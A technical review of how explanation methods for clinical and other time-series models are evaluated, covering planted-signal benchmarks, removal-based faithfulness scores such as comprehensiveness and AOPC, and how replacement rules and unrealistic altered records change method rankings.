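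*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that a flat list of scores can't faithfully describe how a time-series model works as a whole. For example, a list can give high scores to lactate at hour 10 and blood pressure at hour 14, but it can't show that the model's use of one depends on the other. The paper proposes judging explanations by whether they recover a network of such dependencies over time. It leaves open how to build a method that meets this standard.

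## Tests on data where the right answer was planted

Theoretical arguments show how a selection can go wrong, but not how often. To find out, researchers generate artificial records in which they know where the information is. They fill a grid of channels and time steps with random background series, add a signal to certain channels at certain times, and let only that signal determine the label. Then they train a network to predict the label, apply an explanation method, and measure how much of the selection falls on the planted cells.

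Precision is the share of selected cells that are planted, and recall is the share of planted cells that the method selects. Suppose 10 of 100 cells are planted, and a method selects 20 cells, 8 of them planted. Its precision is 40% and its recall is 80%. A random selection would have a precision of about 10%, so a precision score is hard to interpret without knowing what share of cells are planted.

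Most methods give each cell a score between 0 and 1, and the selection depends on the cut-off. AUPRC works as it does for predicted risks, but with cells in place of patients. Many studies also report mean precision and mean recall over all cut-offs $\tau$:

$$\text{mean precision} = \int_0^1 \frac{|A \cap S(\tau)|}{|S(\tau)|}\,d\tau, \qquad \text{mean recall} = \int_0^1 \frac{|A \cap S(\tau)|}{|A|}\,d\tau$$

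Here $A$ is the set of planted cells and $S(\tau)$ is the set of cells that score at least $\tau$.

### LAXCAT compared with an even spread of attention

Hsieh and colleagues tested LAXCAT's joint weights on recordings with three channels and 50 time points. The channels followed a cosine, a sine and an exponential curve, all with added noise. In half the recordings, the researchers added a square wave to the first channel, with a random start, length and height. The network had to detect whether a recording contained a square wave. Their score is the percentage of all attention that falls on the first channel during the square wave.

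LAXCAT put 10.93% of its attention on the planted region, and the older IMV-LSTM put 7.91% there. Spreading attention evenly over the 150 cells would give a wave of $L$ points a share of $L/150$, which equals LAXCAT's score when $L$ is about 16 and IMV-LSTM's when $L$ is about 12. Hsieh and colleagues don't report the average length of the waves, but if it was 17 points or more, LAXCAT did worse than an even spread.

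The score is also harsh on attention to other parts of the first channel, which isn't necessarily a mistake because a network can rule out a wave only by checking the whole channel. Reporting the first channel's total share of attention would have helped, because an even spread would give it a third.

The published details do allow a comparison for the hand-movement task. Each recording has 15 EEG channels and lasts four seconds, and the person starts moving a fist halfway through. Hsieh and colleagues counted attention as correct if it fell on the channels near the motor cortex after the movement began. Seven of 15 channels for half the time gives an even spread a score of $\tfrac{7}{15} \times \tfrac{1}{2}$, or 23.3%. LAXCAT scored 24.17%, IMV-LSTM 22.08% and DARNN 19.91%. LAXCAT was thus less than one percentage point above an even spread, and both older attention networks were below it.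 (The list of target electrodes names C2 twice. If there were really only six, an even spread would score 20%.)

Hsieh and colleagues also show maps for two people in which LAXCAT attends to the right side of the brain for left-hand movements and the left side for right-hand movements. This matches known brain function, but the average score suggests that such concentration was not typical. This task has no planted answer either. The target region comes from knowledge of the brain, so even a high score would mainly have shown that the weights were plausible.

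### Right time steps, wrong channels

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, ran a much larger test on 70 datasets, each with 50 channels and 50 time steps, using seven kinds of background series. In most datasets, they added 1 to every planted cell for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The planted cells formed a large block, a small block, a block that moved between records, a few time steps across most channels, or a few channels across most time steps. The networks included LSTMs, temporal convolutional networks and transformers. The main results cover only networks with accuracy above 95%.

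Ismail and colleagues compared ten explanation methods, including integrated gradients, several Shapley methods and methods that replace inputs one at a time. Most did poorly, and some were hard to distinguish from a random ranking. The methods often found the right time steps but gave high scores to almost every channel at those steps. On hospital data, such a method might correctly mark hour 14 but highlight temperature and sodium along with the blood pressure reading that mattered.

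The type of network affected the scores more than the explanation method did. The methods highlighted the right cells when a convolutional network processed the whole grid as an image. They also worked on a temporal convolutional network with a single channel, but not on one with many channels. Ismail and colleagues do not establish the exact cause.

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, finds the time steps first and the channels second. Let $R(X)$ be the grid of importance scores from any existing method. The first step sets all channels at time $t$ to zero, recalculates the scores and adds up how much they change across the grid:

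$$\Delta_t = \sum_{\text{all cells}} \big|R(X) - R(X \text{ without time } t)\big|$$

If $\Delta_t$ exceeds a threshold, the second step does the same for each channel $i$, which gives $\Delta_i$. The final score of a cell is $\Delta_t \times \Delta_i$. Applied to plain gradients on a temporal convolutional network, this improved every measure:

| Method | Fixed block: AUPRC | Precision | Recall | Moving block: AUPRC | Precision | Recall |
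|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.328 | 0.457 | 0.225 | 0.229 | 0.394 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.344 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.435 |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.399 | 0.381 | 0.471 | 0.335 | 0.326 | 0.456 |

(Ismail and colleagues calculate precision and recall slightly differently from the formulas above, weighting each cell by its importance score.)

The gains are real but modest. In the standard version of the block tests, more than 35% of the cells are planted, so a random selection would have a precision above 0.35, and a precision of 0.381 is probably not much better. The method also takes a lot of computation. On a grid of 37 channels and 48 hours, it could require 1,824 recalculations for one patient, although a version that scores hours and channels independently needs only 85.

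A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of the paper objected that six of the seven original datasets were images with one axis relabelled as time. The published version partly answers this by using proper time-series processes for the background. But the planted signal is usually still a constant added to a rectangle of the data, unlike a slow rise in creatinine. *WinTSR* (2024) criticises earlier benchmarks for relying on simple networks such as LSTMs. It adapts the rescaling method to time windows and tests it on recent architectures, including large pretrained models.

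### Two definitions of the right answer

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT, which scores each measurement by how much of the change in the prediction it explains, on three kinds of artificial data. In the simplest, three channels contain random spikes, and the label switches from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one particular channel, so that spike is the right answer. FIT reached an AUPRC of 0.866, and a simpler method that replaces each value with one drawn from the same channel reached 0.932. Integrated gradients scored 0.671 because it also highlighted later spikes in the same channel. RETAIN's attention scored 0.001, with an AUROC of 0.249, which is worse than guessing. RETAIN's scores apply to the attention in its own network, while the other methods all explained the same recurrent network.

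The second test has a hidden state, which might stand for a patient being stable or unstable. In one state the label depends on one channel, and in the other it depends on a different channel. Tonekaboni and colleagues counted only the relevant channel at the moment of a state change as correct. Crabbé and van der Schaar later repeated the experiment for Dynamask but counted the relevant channel at every time step. The change of definition reversed the order of FIT and integrated gradients:

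| Method | Only at state changes: AUPRC | At every step: mean precision | At every step: mean recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.171 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.041 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| RETAIN | 0.031 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| LIME | 0.027 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Dynamask | – | 0.88 | 0.70 |

Under the second definition, exactly a third of the cells are correct answers. Integrated gradients had the best recall partly because it marked 87% of all cells as important, while Dynamask marked 32%. The two methods are closer on AUPRC, where Dynamask scored 0.85 and integrated gradients 0.79.

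Crabbé and van der Schaar describe the data more accurately, because the label depends on one channel at every step, not just when the state changes. But a clinician who has just received an alarm may want to know what changed, which FIT addresses. Each new method performed best under the definition that suited it, so neither experiment shows that either method is more faithful in general.

The third test, with switching features, has three hidden states and smoother signals. FIT's AUPRC was 0.159, compared with 0.048 for the next best method and 0.034 for RETAIN. FIT's advantage depended on its fill-in model. When Tonekaboni and colleagues used forward-filling instead, FIT's AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.53, which is close to chance.

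### TimeX and the results from 2026

Queen and colleagues designed four datasets for TimeX, which trains a copy of the network on masked records. In FreqShapes, the class depends on whether spikes point up or down and whether they occur every 10 or every 17 steps. In SeqComb-UV, it depends on which combination of rising and falling trends the series contains. SeqComb-MV distributes these trends over several channels, and in LowVar the signal is a stretch of unusually steady values. All the methods explained transformers. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* added the latest version of TimeX++ in 2026. The AUPRC scores are:

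| Method | FreqShapes | SeqComb-UV | SeqComb-MV | LowVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.752 | 0.576 | 0.330 | 0.869 |
| Dynamask | 0.220 | 0.442 | 0.314 | 0.139 |
| WinIT | 0.507 | 0.457 | 0.281 | 0.167 |
| TimeX | 0.832 | 0.712 | 0.688 | 0.867 |
| TimeX++ (2026) | 0.891 | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.947 |

Dynamask clearly did best on the hidden-state data, but it does worse than integrated gradients on every dataset here. Its weakness with steady levels probably explains the result on LowVar. On SeqComb-UV, its mean precision is high (0.878) but its mean recall is only 0.103, so it finds only small parts of the trends. TimeX reaches a precision of 0.941 and a recall of 0.338, and the 2026 version of TimeX++ reaches 0.907 and 0.406. Queen and colleagues consider recall less important than precision on these datasets, because the planted signals contain redundant information.

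The 2026 scores for the older methods match, to three decimal places, those that Queen and colleagues published in 2023. So the update shows that TimeX++ does better on the same test, but it isn't independent evidence about the older methods. The ranking would be more convincing if it held on datasets that neither group designed.

Both papers also use ECG recordings of irregular heartbeats, where they treat the QRS complex, the sharp spike in each beat, as the right answer. TimeX++ scores 0.660, TimeX 0.472 and integrated gradients 0.418. As with the motor cortex, this answer comes from medical knowledge, so a faithful explanation would score low if the network detected an irregular rhythm from another part of the beat.

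Baer (2026) points out in *xaitimesynth* that each study builds its artificial data from scratch. Baer's software package generates series with a known signal, records where that signal is and calculates standard scores. Shared tools like this would make it harder for a new method to outperform others just because its developers chose the test.

### When a miss is a faithful report

The planted answer is a fact about the data, and a trained network may not use all of it. In the large-block test by Ismail and colleagues, at least 875 of the 2,500 cells carry the signal. With independent random noise as the background, each planted cell averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A network that simply added up three of these cells would classify about 96% of records correctly:

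$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{3}{\sqrt{3}}\right) \approx 0.96$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Such a network would meet the 95% accuracy requirement while using less than 1% of the planted cells, so a faithful explanation of it would have recall close to zero.

Low precision is stronger evidence against a method, but it isn't conclusive. In some of the datasets, each value depends on the previous one, so a network can use cells just before the block to estimate the background and subtract it, which makes the added constant easier to detect. A faithful method should highlight those cells if the network uses them, even though they contain no planted signal. Similarly, the methods may have failed to separate channels because they explained the temporal convolutional networks incorrectly, or because those networks did respond to irrelevant channels.

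Ismail and colleagues required high accuracy, but this rules out only networks that failed to learn the task. Tonekaboni and colleagues likewise kept their spike task simple, and their network reached an AUROC of 0.99.

Another safeguard is to make shortcuts harder. In SeqComb-UV, the four classes are two rising trends, two falling trends, one of each, and neither. A network that detects only one rising trend can't tell the first class from the third, so it has to find both trends. But it doesn't need every time step in a trend. Similarly, in FreqShapes, two neighbouring spikes reveal both the direction and the spacing, but the planted answer includes all the spikes.

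Ismail and colleagues also tested which cells the network's accuracy depended on, by replacing highlighted cells and measuring the loss of accuracy. Because they had generated the data, they could draw realistic replacements from the same background process. The methods whose highlighted cells caused the steepest loss when replaced usually had the lowest precision and recall, so the two tests don't measure the same thing. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) also applies both kinds of test to the same artificial data, and *TimeSliver* (2026) uses retraining in addition to planted answers.

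Tonekaboni and colleagues tested whether FIT's importance rankings depend on the trained network. They gradually replaced the trained weights with random ones and compared the new rankings with the originals. The rankings became less and less alike, as they should. If they had stayed the same, they would have reflected the data and not the network. This test can expose a method whose rankings don't depend on the network, but it can't show that the original ranking was correct.

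The strongest safeguard is to test on a model that needs no training. Crabbé and van der Schaar wrote a function that adds up the squares of chosen channels at chosen times, so the planted cells are exactly the ones the model uses. All the methods they tested had a mean precision of at least 0.99. Dynamask's mean recall was 0.58 when few channels mattered and 0.68 when few time steps did, compared with 0.14 to 0.16 for the other methods.

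Even this gap is partly due to how the methods are scored. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives each relevant cell a score of exactly $x^2$, which is its true contribution to the sum. Cells with small values therefore get small scores and fall below even low cut-offs, which reduces mean recall. Dynamask does better on this measure because it pushes its scores towards 0 or 1. Since the function involves no learning, success on it doesn't show that a method can explain a trained network that mixes dozens of channels over many hours.

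## Removing the highlighted inputs and watching the prediction

Researchers can test a selection on real hospital records even though they don't know in advance which measurements matter. They remove the highlighted measurements, run the same model again and record how much the prediction changes. If a mortality model relied on the blood pressure readings between hours 10 and 14, removing those readings should change its predicted risk.

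Removing the highlighted inputs tests what the model uses, whereas a planted answer shows only where the information is. But most models need a value for every sensor at every time step, so the researcher has to choose a replacement for each removed reading.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the perturbation curve

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of language models, defines the two scores that most of these studies use. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted class for the full record $x$, and let $S$ be the selected inputs:

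$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } S), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(\text{only } S)$$

A good selection has high comprehensiveness, because removing important inputs should lower the predicted probability, and low sufficiency, because those inputs should support the prediction on their own.

The earlier example with two sensors and two windows has a score of 0.66, which the function $\sigma$ converts into a probability of 0.659. If we remove an input by setting its content to zero and hold the attention weights fixed, the results are:

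| Input | Weight | Contribution | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, window 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.023 | 0.134 |
| Blood pressure, window 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.023 | 0.134 |
| Heart rate, window 2 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.014 | 0.144 |
| Blood pressure, window 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.095 | 0.061 |

Heart rate in window 2 has the largest weight but the worst result on both scores. Removing it lowers the probability by only 0.014, compared with 0.095 for blood pressure in the same window.

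In a working attention model, the weights may change when an input is removed. With the rescaling described earlier, dropping heart rate in window 2 raises the probability to 0.82, so that input's comprehensiveness becomes −0.16.

An input can have a comprehensiveness of zero even when the model uses it. Suppose a high lactate or a low blood pressure is enough on its own for a predicted risk of 50%, and a patient has both. Removing either one leaves the risk at 50%, so each has a comprehensiveness of zero. Each also has a sufficiency of zero, which is a perfect score, because keeping only that input leaves the risk at 50% too. This is one reason to report both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

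The scores also depend on how many inputs the selection includes. To avoid relying on one cut-off, researchers remove inputs in order of importance and average the falls in probability. This average is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big[p(x) - p(x \text{ without } S_k)\big]$$

Here $S_k$ contains the inputs removed by step $k$, and $S_0$ is empty. In the example, removing inputs in order of their weights lowers the probability by 0.014, 0.109, 0.134 and 0.159, which gives an AOPC of 0.083. Removing them in order of their contributions lowers it by 0.095, 0.119, 0.144 and 0.159, which gives an AOPC of 0.104. Both curves end at the same point because all the inputs have been removed by then, but a better ranking lowers the probability more in the earlier steps.

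These scores can differ from plausibility, as the film-review results in *ERASER* show. Attention's selections matched the words that people had marked as evidence better than LIME's did, with an AUPRC of 0.417 against 0.280. But removing attention's top words lowered the predicted probability by only 0.129 on average, compared with 0.187 for LIME's top words and 0.058 for random words.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes these scores among several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent. Another measure checks only whether the contributions add up to the correct total, which integrated gradients guarantees by design.

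### Six methods on MIMIC-IV

Some earlier clinical benchmarks reported pessimistic findings. Brankovic and colleagues (2024) described popular explanation methods in their title as "Untrustworthy but could be useful". Fan and colleagues criticise that study and several others for covering few combinations of models and tasks and for leaving out newer attention-based methods.

Their own benchmark uses three MIMIC-IV tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis. For each task they trained StageNet, StageNet with an added attention layer, and a transformer, for a total of nine model-task pairs. They explained about 1,000 randomly chosen samples per task with six methods: integrated gradients, KernelSHAP, LIME, gradient-weighted attention, DeepLIFT and GIM. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity for a patient with its activity for a reference record and traces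 the differences back to the inputs in a single pass. GIM adjusts gradients to allow for the way attention redistributes its weights.

Fan and colleagues ranked the methods by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency) and included random highlighting as a baseline. Gradient-weighted attention works only on models with attention, so it has six pairs instead of nine.

| Method | Beat random highlighting | Beat integrated gradients |
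|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

LIME would have taken an estimated 64 hours to explain every prediction in the mortality dataset. Because gradient-weighted attention is also about 15 times faster than integrated gradients, Fan and colleagues recommend it for models with attention layers. They recommend integrated gradients for other models.

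LIME and DeepLIFT are fairly hard to trust, because each did worse than random highlighting in a third of its tests. LIME might have done better with more than the 200 samples it used per explanation, but that would have made it even slower. DeepLIFT's three losses all involved models with attention. Fan and colleagues suggest that its layer-by-layer calculation works poorly when attention shifts weight to other inputs.

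The evidence that gradient-weighted attention is more faithful than integrated gradients is weaker. If the two were equally good, a given method would still win at least four of six independent comparisons about a third of the time. The table reports only wins, not their margins, and the six comparisons are not fully independent because they share datasets and models. The speed advantage is the better reason to prefer gradient-weighted attention.

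The ranking formula is also more sensitive to comprehensiveness than to sufficiency when both scores are small. Doubling comprehensiveness from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the result, while doubling sufficiency from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces it by only 11%.

The rarity of ketoacidosis raises a further problem. Given the transformer's accuracy of 99.68% and F1 score of 0.09, at most about 0.3% of the samples are positive, so a random 1,000 would contain at most about three. The results for this task therefore mainly concern explanations for people who did not develop the condition.

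Raw attention weights were not among the six methods. The benchmark results support combining attention with gradients, but they provide no evidence that the weights alone explain predictions faithfully.

### Raw attention and temporal islands

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, did test raw attention, as a baseline for a method of their own. That method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another model's internal numbers as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary. The dictionary has 1,280 entries, which Yeo and colleagues call concepts. Each concept links up to three variables with up to four time windows, or islands. An island is a bell-shaped curve with centre $\mu$ and width $\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is now a number of hours:

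$$g(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

An island centred on hour 24 with a width of 3 has a value of 1 at hour 24, 0.61 at hour 27 and 0.14 at hour 30. One concept, labelled "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria" (low urine output), combines urea, creatinine and urine output.

The risk model stays unchanged throughout. After the dictionary has learned to reproduce the model's internal numbers, a second network, the selector, learns which islands matter for each patient. Training rewards the selector when the selected islands alone reproduce the model's output, and when removing them changes that output. These goals closely resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so the method is trained on something close to the measures later used to evaluate it.

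Yeo and colleagues used 48-hour records from 28,626 stays in MIMIC-III and 46,140 in MIMIC-IV, with up to 135 variables. Their models predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and stays longer than seven days. The first was a transformer that sorts measurements into bins, and the second was the same transformer with pretraining. The other three, HyMaTE, BAT and STraTS, are published designs for hospital records. In the main test, the patient's nearest other reading of the same variable replaced each removed measurement. The AOPC scores, averaged over tasks and datasets, were:

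| Method | Transformer | Pretrained transformer | HyMaTE | BAT | STraTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal islands | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.097 | 0.043 | 0.016 |
| Raw attention | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.051 | – | 0.016 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| Temporal saliency rescaling | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.037 | 0.071 |
| Dynamask | 0.019 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
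| Random | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

On the first transformer, removing the measurements with the most attention lowered the predicted probability by an average of 5.3 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for random measurements. Raw attention therefore contains information about what the model uses. But integrated gradients scored higher than raw attention on three of the four models with attention results, and practically the same on the fourth, HyMaTE. Because Yeo and colleagues did not test gradient-weighted attention, neither benchmark shows how much weighting attention by gradients improves on raw attention.

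Dynamask's low scores are hard to interpret because Yeo and colleagues had to adapt the mask methods to models that process lists of measurements instead of full grids. They left TimeX, TimeX++ and Extremal Mask out of the main comparison because all three scored close to random, probably as a result of failed adaptations. Adaptation may also have lowered Dynamask's scores, and those scores are weak evidence of how it would perform on dense recordings such as EEG.

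The temporal island method performed best on four of the five models. The exception was STraTS, whose layers repeatedly average their input and output. The dictionary relies on differences between measurements, and this averaging blurs them.

Training for the test does not explain the whole advantage. When Yeo and colleagues trained a selector with the same goals on the model's internal numbers, without a dictionary, its AOPC for predicting death on MIMIC-III was 0.038, against 0.149 for the full method. Removing the islands lowered the full method's score only to 0.145, and removing the penalty that keeps each concept within one organ system raised it to 0.184. Both parts make concepts easier to read, but neither makes the selection much more faithful by this measure.

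The baselines look worse on tests of sufficiency. In the same mortality task, Yeo and colleagues kept only the 10% of measurements that each method ranked highest. The predicted probability fell by 0.164 with integrated gradients, 0.091 with attention and 0.056 with a random 10%. It was almost unchanged with the temporal island method. A random 10% may preserve the prediction better because it represents the whole record, while integrated gradients concentrates on unusual readings. On MIMIC-IV, attention did slightly better than random selection, but integrated gradients still did slightly worse.

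The results so far are all averages, which can hide failures. An average fall of 10 percentage points could mean 10 points for every patient, or 50 points for one patient in five and none for the rest. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) therefore reports the distribution of falls across individual time series as well as the average curve.

### Organ failure, repeatability and clinicians' ratings

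Yeo and colleagues also tested whether the selections were plausible by checking whether each method gave more importance to readings that add points to the SOFA score, which rates failure in each of six organ systems from 0 to 4. On the first transformer, the AUROC was 0.593 for temporal islands, 0.570 for attention, 0.545 for integrated gradients, 0.510 for Dynamask and 0.502 for random scores.

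Agreement was therefore weak for every method and varied greatly between tasks. The temporal island method reached 0.756 for deaths in MIMIC-III but only 0.312 for long stays in MIMIC-IV, so there it tended to highlight readings without signs of organ failure. Those selections could still be faithful, because a normal reading can be a good reason to predict a short stay. WinIT, by contrast, had the second-highest agreement with SOFA on this transformer, at 0.578, but removing the measurements it highlighted lowered the predicted probability by only 0.020.

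Yeo and colleagues put plausibility ahead of faithfulness when they chose which single layer of the risk model the temporal island method reads. For the pretrained transformer, faithfulness on MIMIC-III deaths, measured by AOPC, was 0.216 with the fourth-last layer and 0.091 with the third-last. They chose the third-last because agreement with SOFA fell to near chance on several tasks with the fourth-last.

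To test repeatability, the dictionary and selector were trained three times on one unchanged risk model. After similar concepts were matched between runs, 77% of pairs shared at least two of their three main variables, compared with 1.2% of random pairs. In a separate test, where only the selector was retrained and the dictionary stayed fixed, two runs had about 53 of their top 64 concepts in common for the same patient. The explanation method therefore has good repeatability, but these tests didn't examine what happens when the hospital retrains the risk model.

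When Yeo and colleagues built dictionaries for different risk models, the variable groupings were again similar, but the importance of the concepts varied much more between models. The groupings probably come mostly from the data, while their importance depends on the model.

A language model wrote the concept labels. Four clinicians, each with at least ten years of experience, rated 30 of them for accuracy. Their average scores were between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5, though they disagreed fairly often about individual labels. The clinicians saw each concept's variables and example patients, so their ratings show that the labels usually fit the patterns, but not that the risk model relied on those patterns.

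For 50 patients, the clinicians then compared short texts that a language model had written from either the concepts or integrated gradients. By majority vote, they judged the concept-based text better at identifying clinical patterns in 39 cases and worse in 4. They found it more useful for deciding what to do next in 23 cases and less useful in 9. They judged each kind of text more faithful to its source in 4 cases, with 42 ties. This last comparison did not test whether the highlighted inputs were faithful to the model.

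Most of the preference for the concept-based text came from its labels. A language model judge preferred that text for identifying clinical patterns by 33 to 15. When Yeo and colleagues removed the labels and descriptions, the result was nearly even, at 24 to 23. When they instead let a language model summarise the inputs selected by integrated gradients before writing the text, the judge preferred the integrated-gradients text by 39 to 11. A reader may therefore prefer an explanation for its wording, even if its selection of inputs is no better.

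### How the replacement value changes the ranking

Yeo and colleagues repeated their removal test with two other replacement rules. The first deletes the measurement entirely, and the second substitutes the variable's median in the training data. On the first transformer, the three rules gave these AOPC scores:

| Method | Deletion | Median | Nearest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal islands | 0.197 | 0.092 | 0.086 |
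| Raw attention | 0.191 | 0.085 | 0.053 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.112 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| Dynamask | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.019 |
| Random | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.002 |

With deletion, attention is far ahead of integrated gradients and almost equal to temporal islands. With the median, integrated gradients comes first. On HyMaTE, attention beats every other method with deletion, scoring 0.143. On STraTS, Dynamask scores best with deletion, integrated gradients with the median, and temporal saliency rescaling with the nearest reading. A claim that one method is the most faithful is therefore incomplete without the replacement rule.

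The rules for removing an input remove different information. Suppose a patient's lactate readings are 4.8, 5.0 and 5.3, and the median in the training data is 1.6. Deleting the middle reading removes both its value and the fact that someone ordered the test. Replacing it with 1.6 keeps the evidence that the test was ordered but makes the result look ordinary. Replacing it with 4.8, the reading closest in time, barely changes the input.

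Attention led by a large margin under deletion, which may mean that it highlights measurements whose presence matters to the model, whatever their value. Integrated gradients had an advantage under the median rule because Yeo and colleagues also used the median as the method's baseline. They had tried a baseline closer to having no measurement, but chose the median because it gave better faithfulness scores.

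Their main rule is to replace a removed value with the nearest reading, because this gives the most realistic record. But like Dynamask's averaging, this rule can miss a model's reliance on a steady level, such as this patient's lactate of about 5. It also has no obvious replacement for a variable that staff measured only once, such as lactate in the PhysioNet example.

*Metrics and Evaluations of Time Series Explanations* (Fouladgar, Alirezaie and Främling, 2022) describes two earlier tests for time series. One reverses the order of the values in an important stretch, and the other replaces them all with their mean. If a heart rate climbs from 84 to 90 to 120, reversing the values keeps the average but turns the rise into a fall. Replacing them with their mean, 98, removes the trend. Neither change would affect the prediction of a model that uses only the average.

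A practical compromise is to report results for several removal rules and state what information each one removes. If deleting a test result changes the prediction but replacing it with the median does not, the model probably relied more on the presence of the test than on its result.

### Records unlike any in the training data

A record with its highlighted values removed may be unlike any the model has processed before. If the removed values are replaced with zero, the record could show a heart rate of zero throughout an afternoon, which is impossible in a living patient. In standardised data, zero means an average heart rate, but a row that jumps repeatedly between 130 and the exact average is still unnatural. The prediction may then change because the record is strange, even if the removed values were unimportant. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*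 calls this a critical flaw of methods that explain predictions by altering the input.

Ravichandran, Grune and colleagues (2024), in *XAI for Better Exploitation of Text in Medical Decision Support*, provide a useful comparison. Their model predicted death in MIMIC-III from notes and measurements, using an LSTM for the measurements, and had an AUROC of 0.83. They replaced the time points that integrated gradients ranked highest with zeros, and then did the same with random time points:

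| Time points replaced | AUROC, highlighted | AUROC, random |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.664 | 0.726 |
| 10 | 0.595 | 0.674 |
| 15 | 0.585 | 0.632 |

Replacing the highlighted time points caused a larger loss than replacing random ones, so the selection contains some information. However, replacing five random time points still caused a loss of 0.104, 63% of the loss from replacing the highlighted five. With 15 time points, the share was 81%. A study that reported only the first column would have greatly overstated how informative the integrated gradients selection was.

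In the same study, masking 15 random words in the input to a separate text model lowered its AUROC by only 0.001. Fifteen words are a small part of a long note, but the model's pretraining probably also helped. The model was a version of BERT, which learns during pretraining to handle a special symbol in place of missing words. The LSTM had no comparable training with rows of zeros.

Replacing inputs with zeros can also mislead a model. *A Self-explainable Model of Long Time Series* (2025) zeroed the 15% of inputs that its own method, EXCAP, ranked highest in epilepsy recordings. AUROC fell by 63.53%, and in that study a larger fall counts as higher faithfulness. But AUROC can't exceed 1, so it must have ended at about 0.36 or lower, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Losing information should only move a model towards guessing. An AUROC below 0.5 means the model ranked cases in the wrong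 order more often than not, so it was probably treating the zeros as evidence.

For example, replacing part of an EEG with zeros might make it resemble a calm recording. Removing inputs from a seizure recording would then lower the predicted seizure probability whichever inputs were removed, while removing inputs from a calm one would have little effect. An explanation method could therefore appear faithful for one class and useless for the other. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* investigates such differences between classes.

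Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the problem in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They added a second network to a text classifier to recognise whether an input was an original text, only its highlighted words, or the text without those words. The combined system returned the classifier's usual prediction for original texts, full confidence in the predicted class for highlighted words alone, and zero confidence in that class for texts with those words removed.

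On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness score of attention from 0.18 to 0.89. The score for random highlighting rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME had scored without the trick. Predictions and highlighted words for ordinary reviews stayed the same, so the higher scores could not mean that the explanations had become more faithful.

Hospitals are unlikely to encounter a model built this way by accident, but the result still matters because training places few limits on how a network handles records it will never receive in practice. Two models could make the same predictions for every real patient and have very different comprehensiveness scores. Developers who use these scores to choose between models or methods may be rewarding odd behaviour on altered records.

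### Making the altered records more realistic

Recent studies try to remove information without creating an impossible input. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) tests a classifier that describes each stretch of a signal by how strongly it matches a set of learned patterns. The match values add up to one. Replacing them all with zeros breaks this rule, so the study also tries an even spread over the patterns (0.25 each if there are four) and the training-data average for that position. It compares the resulting fall in accuracy with the fall under random and reversed rankings. If removing random stretches, or those ranked least important, lowers accuracy as much as removing those ranked most important, the ranking does not identify the stretches that matter to the classifier.

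With a transformer, researchers can instead use attention masking, which blocks selected parts of the input inside the attention calculation. The model receives nothing from those parts, so researchers don't have to invent replacement values. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compares attention masking with three replacement intensities in breast MRI. Researchers could mask a lactate measurement in a clinical transformer the same way. But the remaining attention weights must still add up to one, so other measurements would gain weight, as in the two-window example. Masking would also hide the fact that staff ordered lactate.

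Yeo and colleagues also deleted concepts from the model's reconstructed internal numbers. Deleting the 26 highest-ranked concepts changed the predicted probability of death by 0.170, compared with 0.099 for 26 chosen at random from the selected concepts. The ranking is clearly better than chance, although the altered internal numbers may be unlike any that real records produce.

A third option is to replace the removed inputs with generated values. The fill-in models that FIT and WinIT use could replace a blood pressure reading with another value that fits the patient's heart rate and earlier pressures. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* describes this approach as promising but still only partly reliable. In its tests, FIT, WinIT and Dynamask tended to miss real influences, while the other kinds of method tended to report false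 ones. Like Extremal Mask's learned values, a good generator can also restore the removed information, for instance by predicting mean pressure from systolic pressure.

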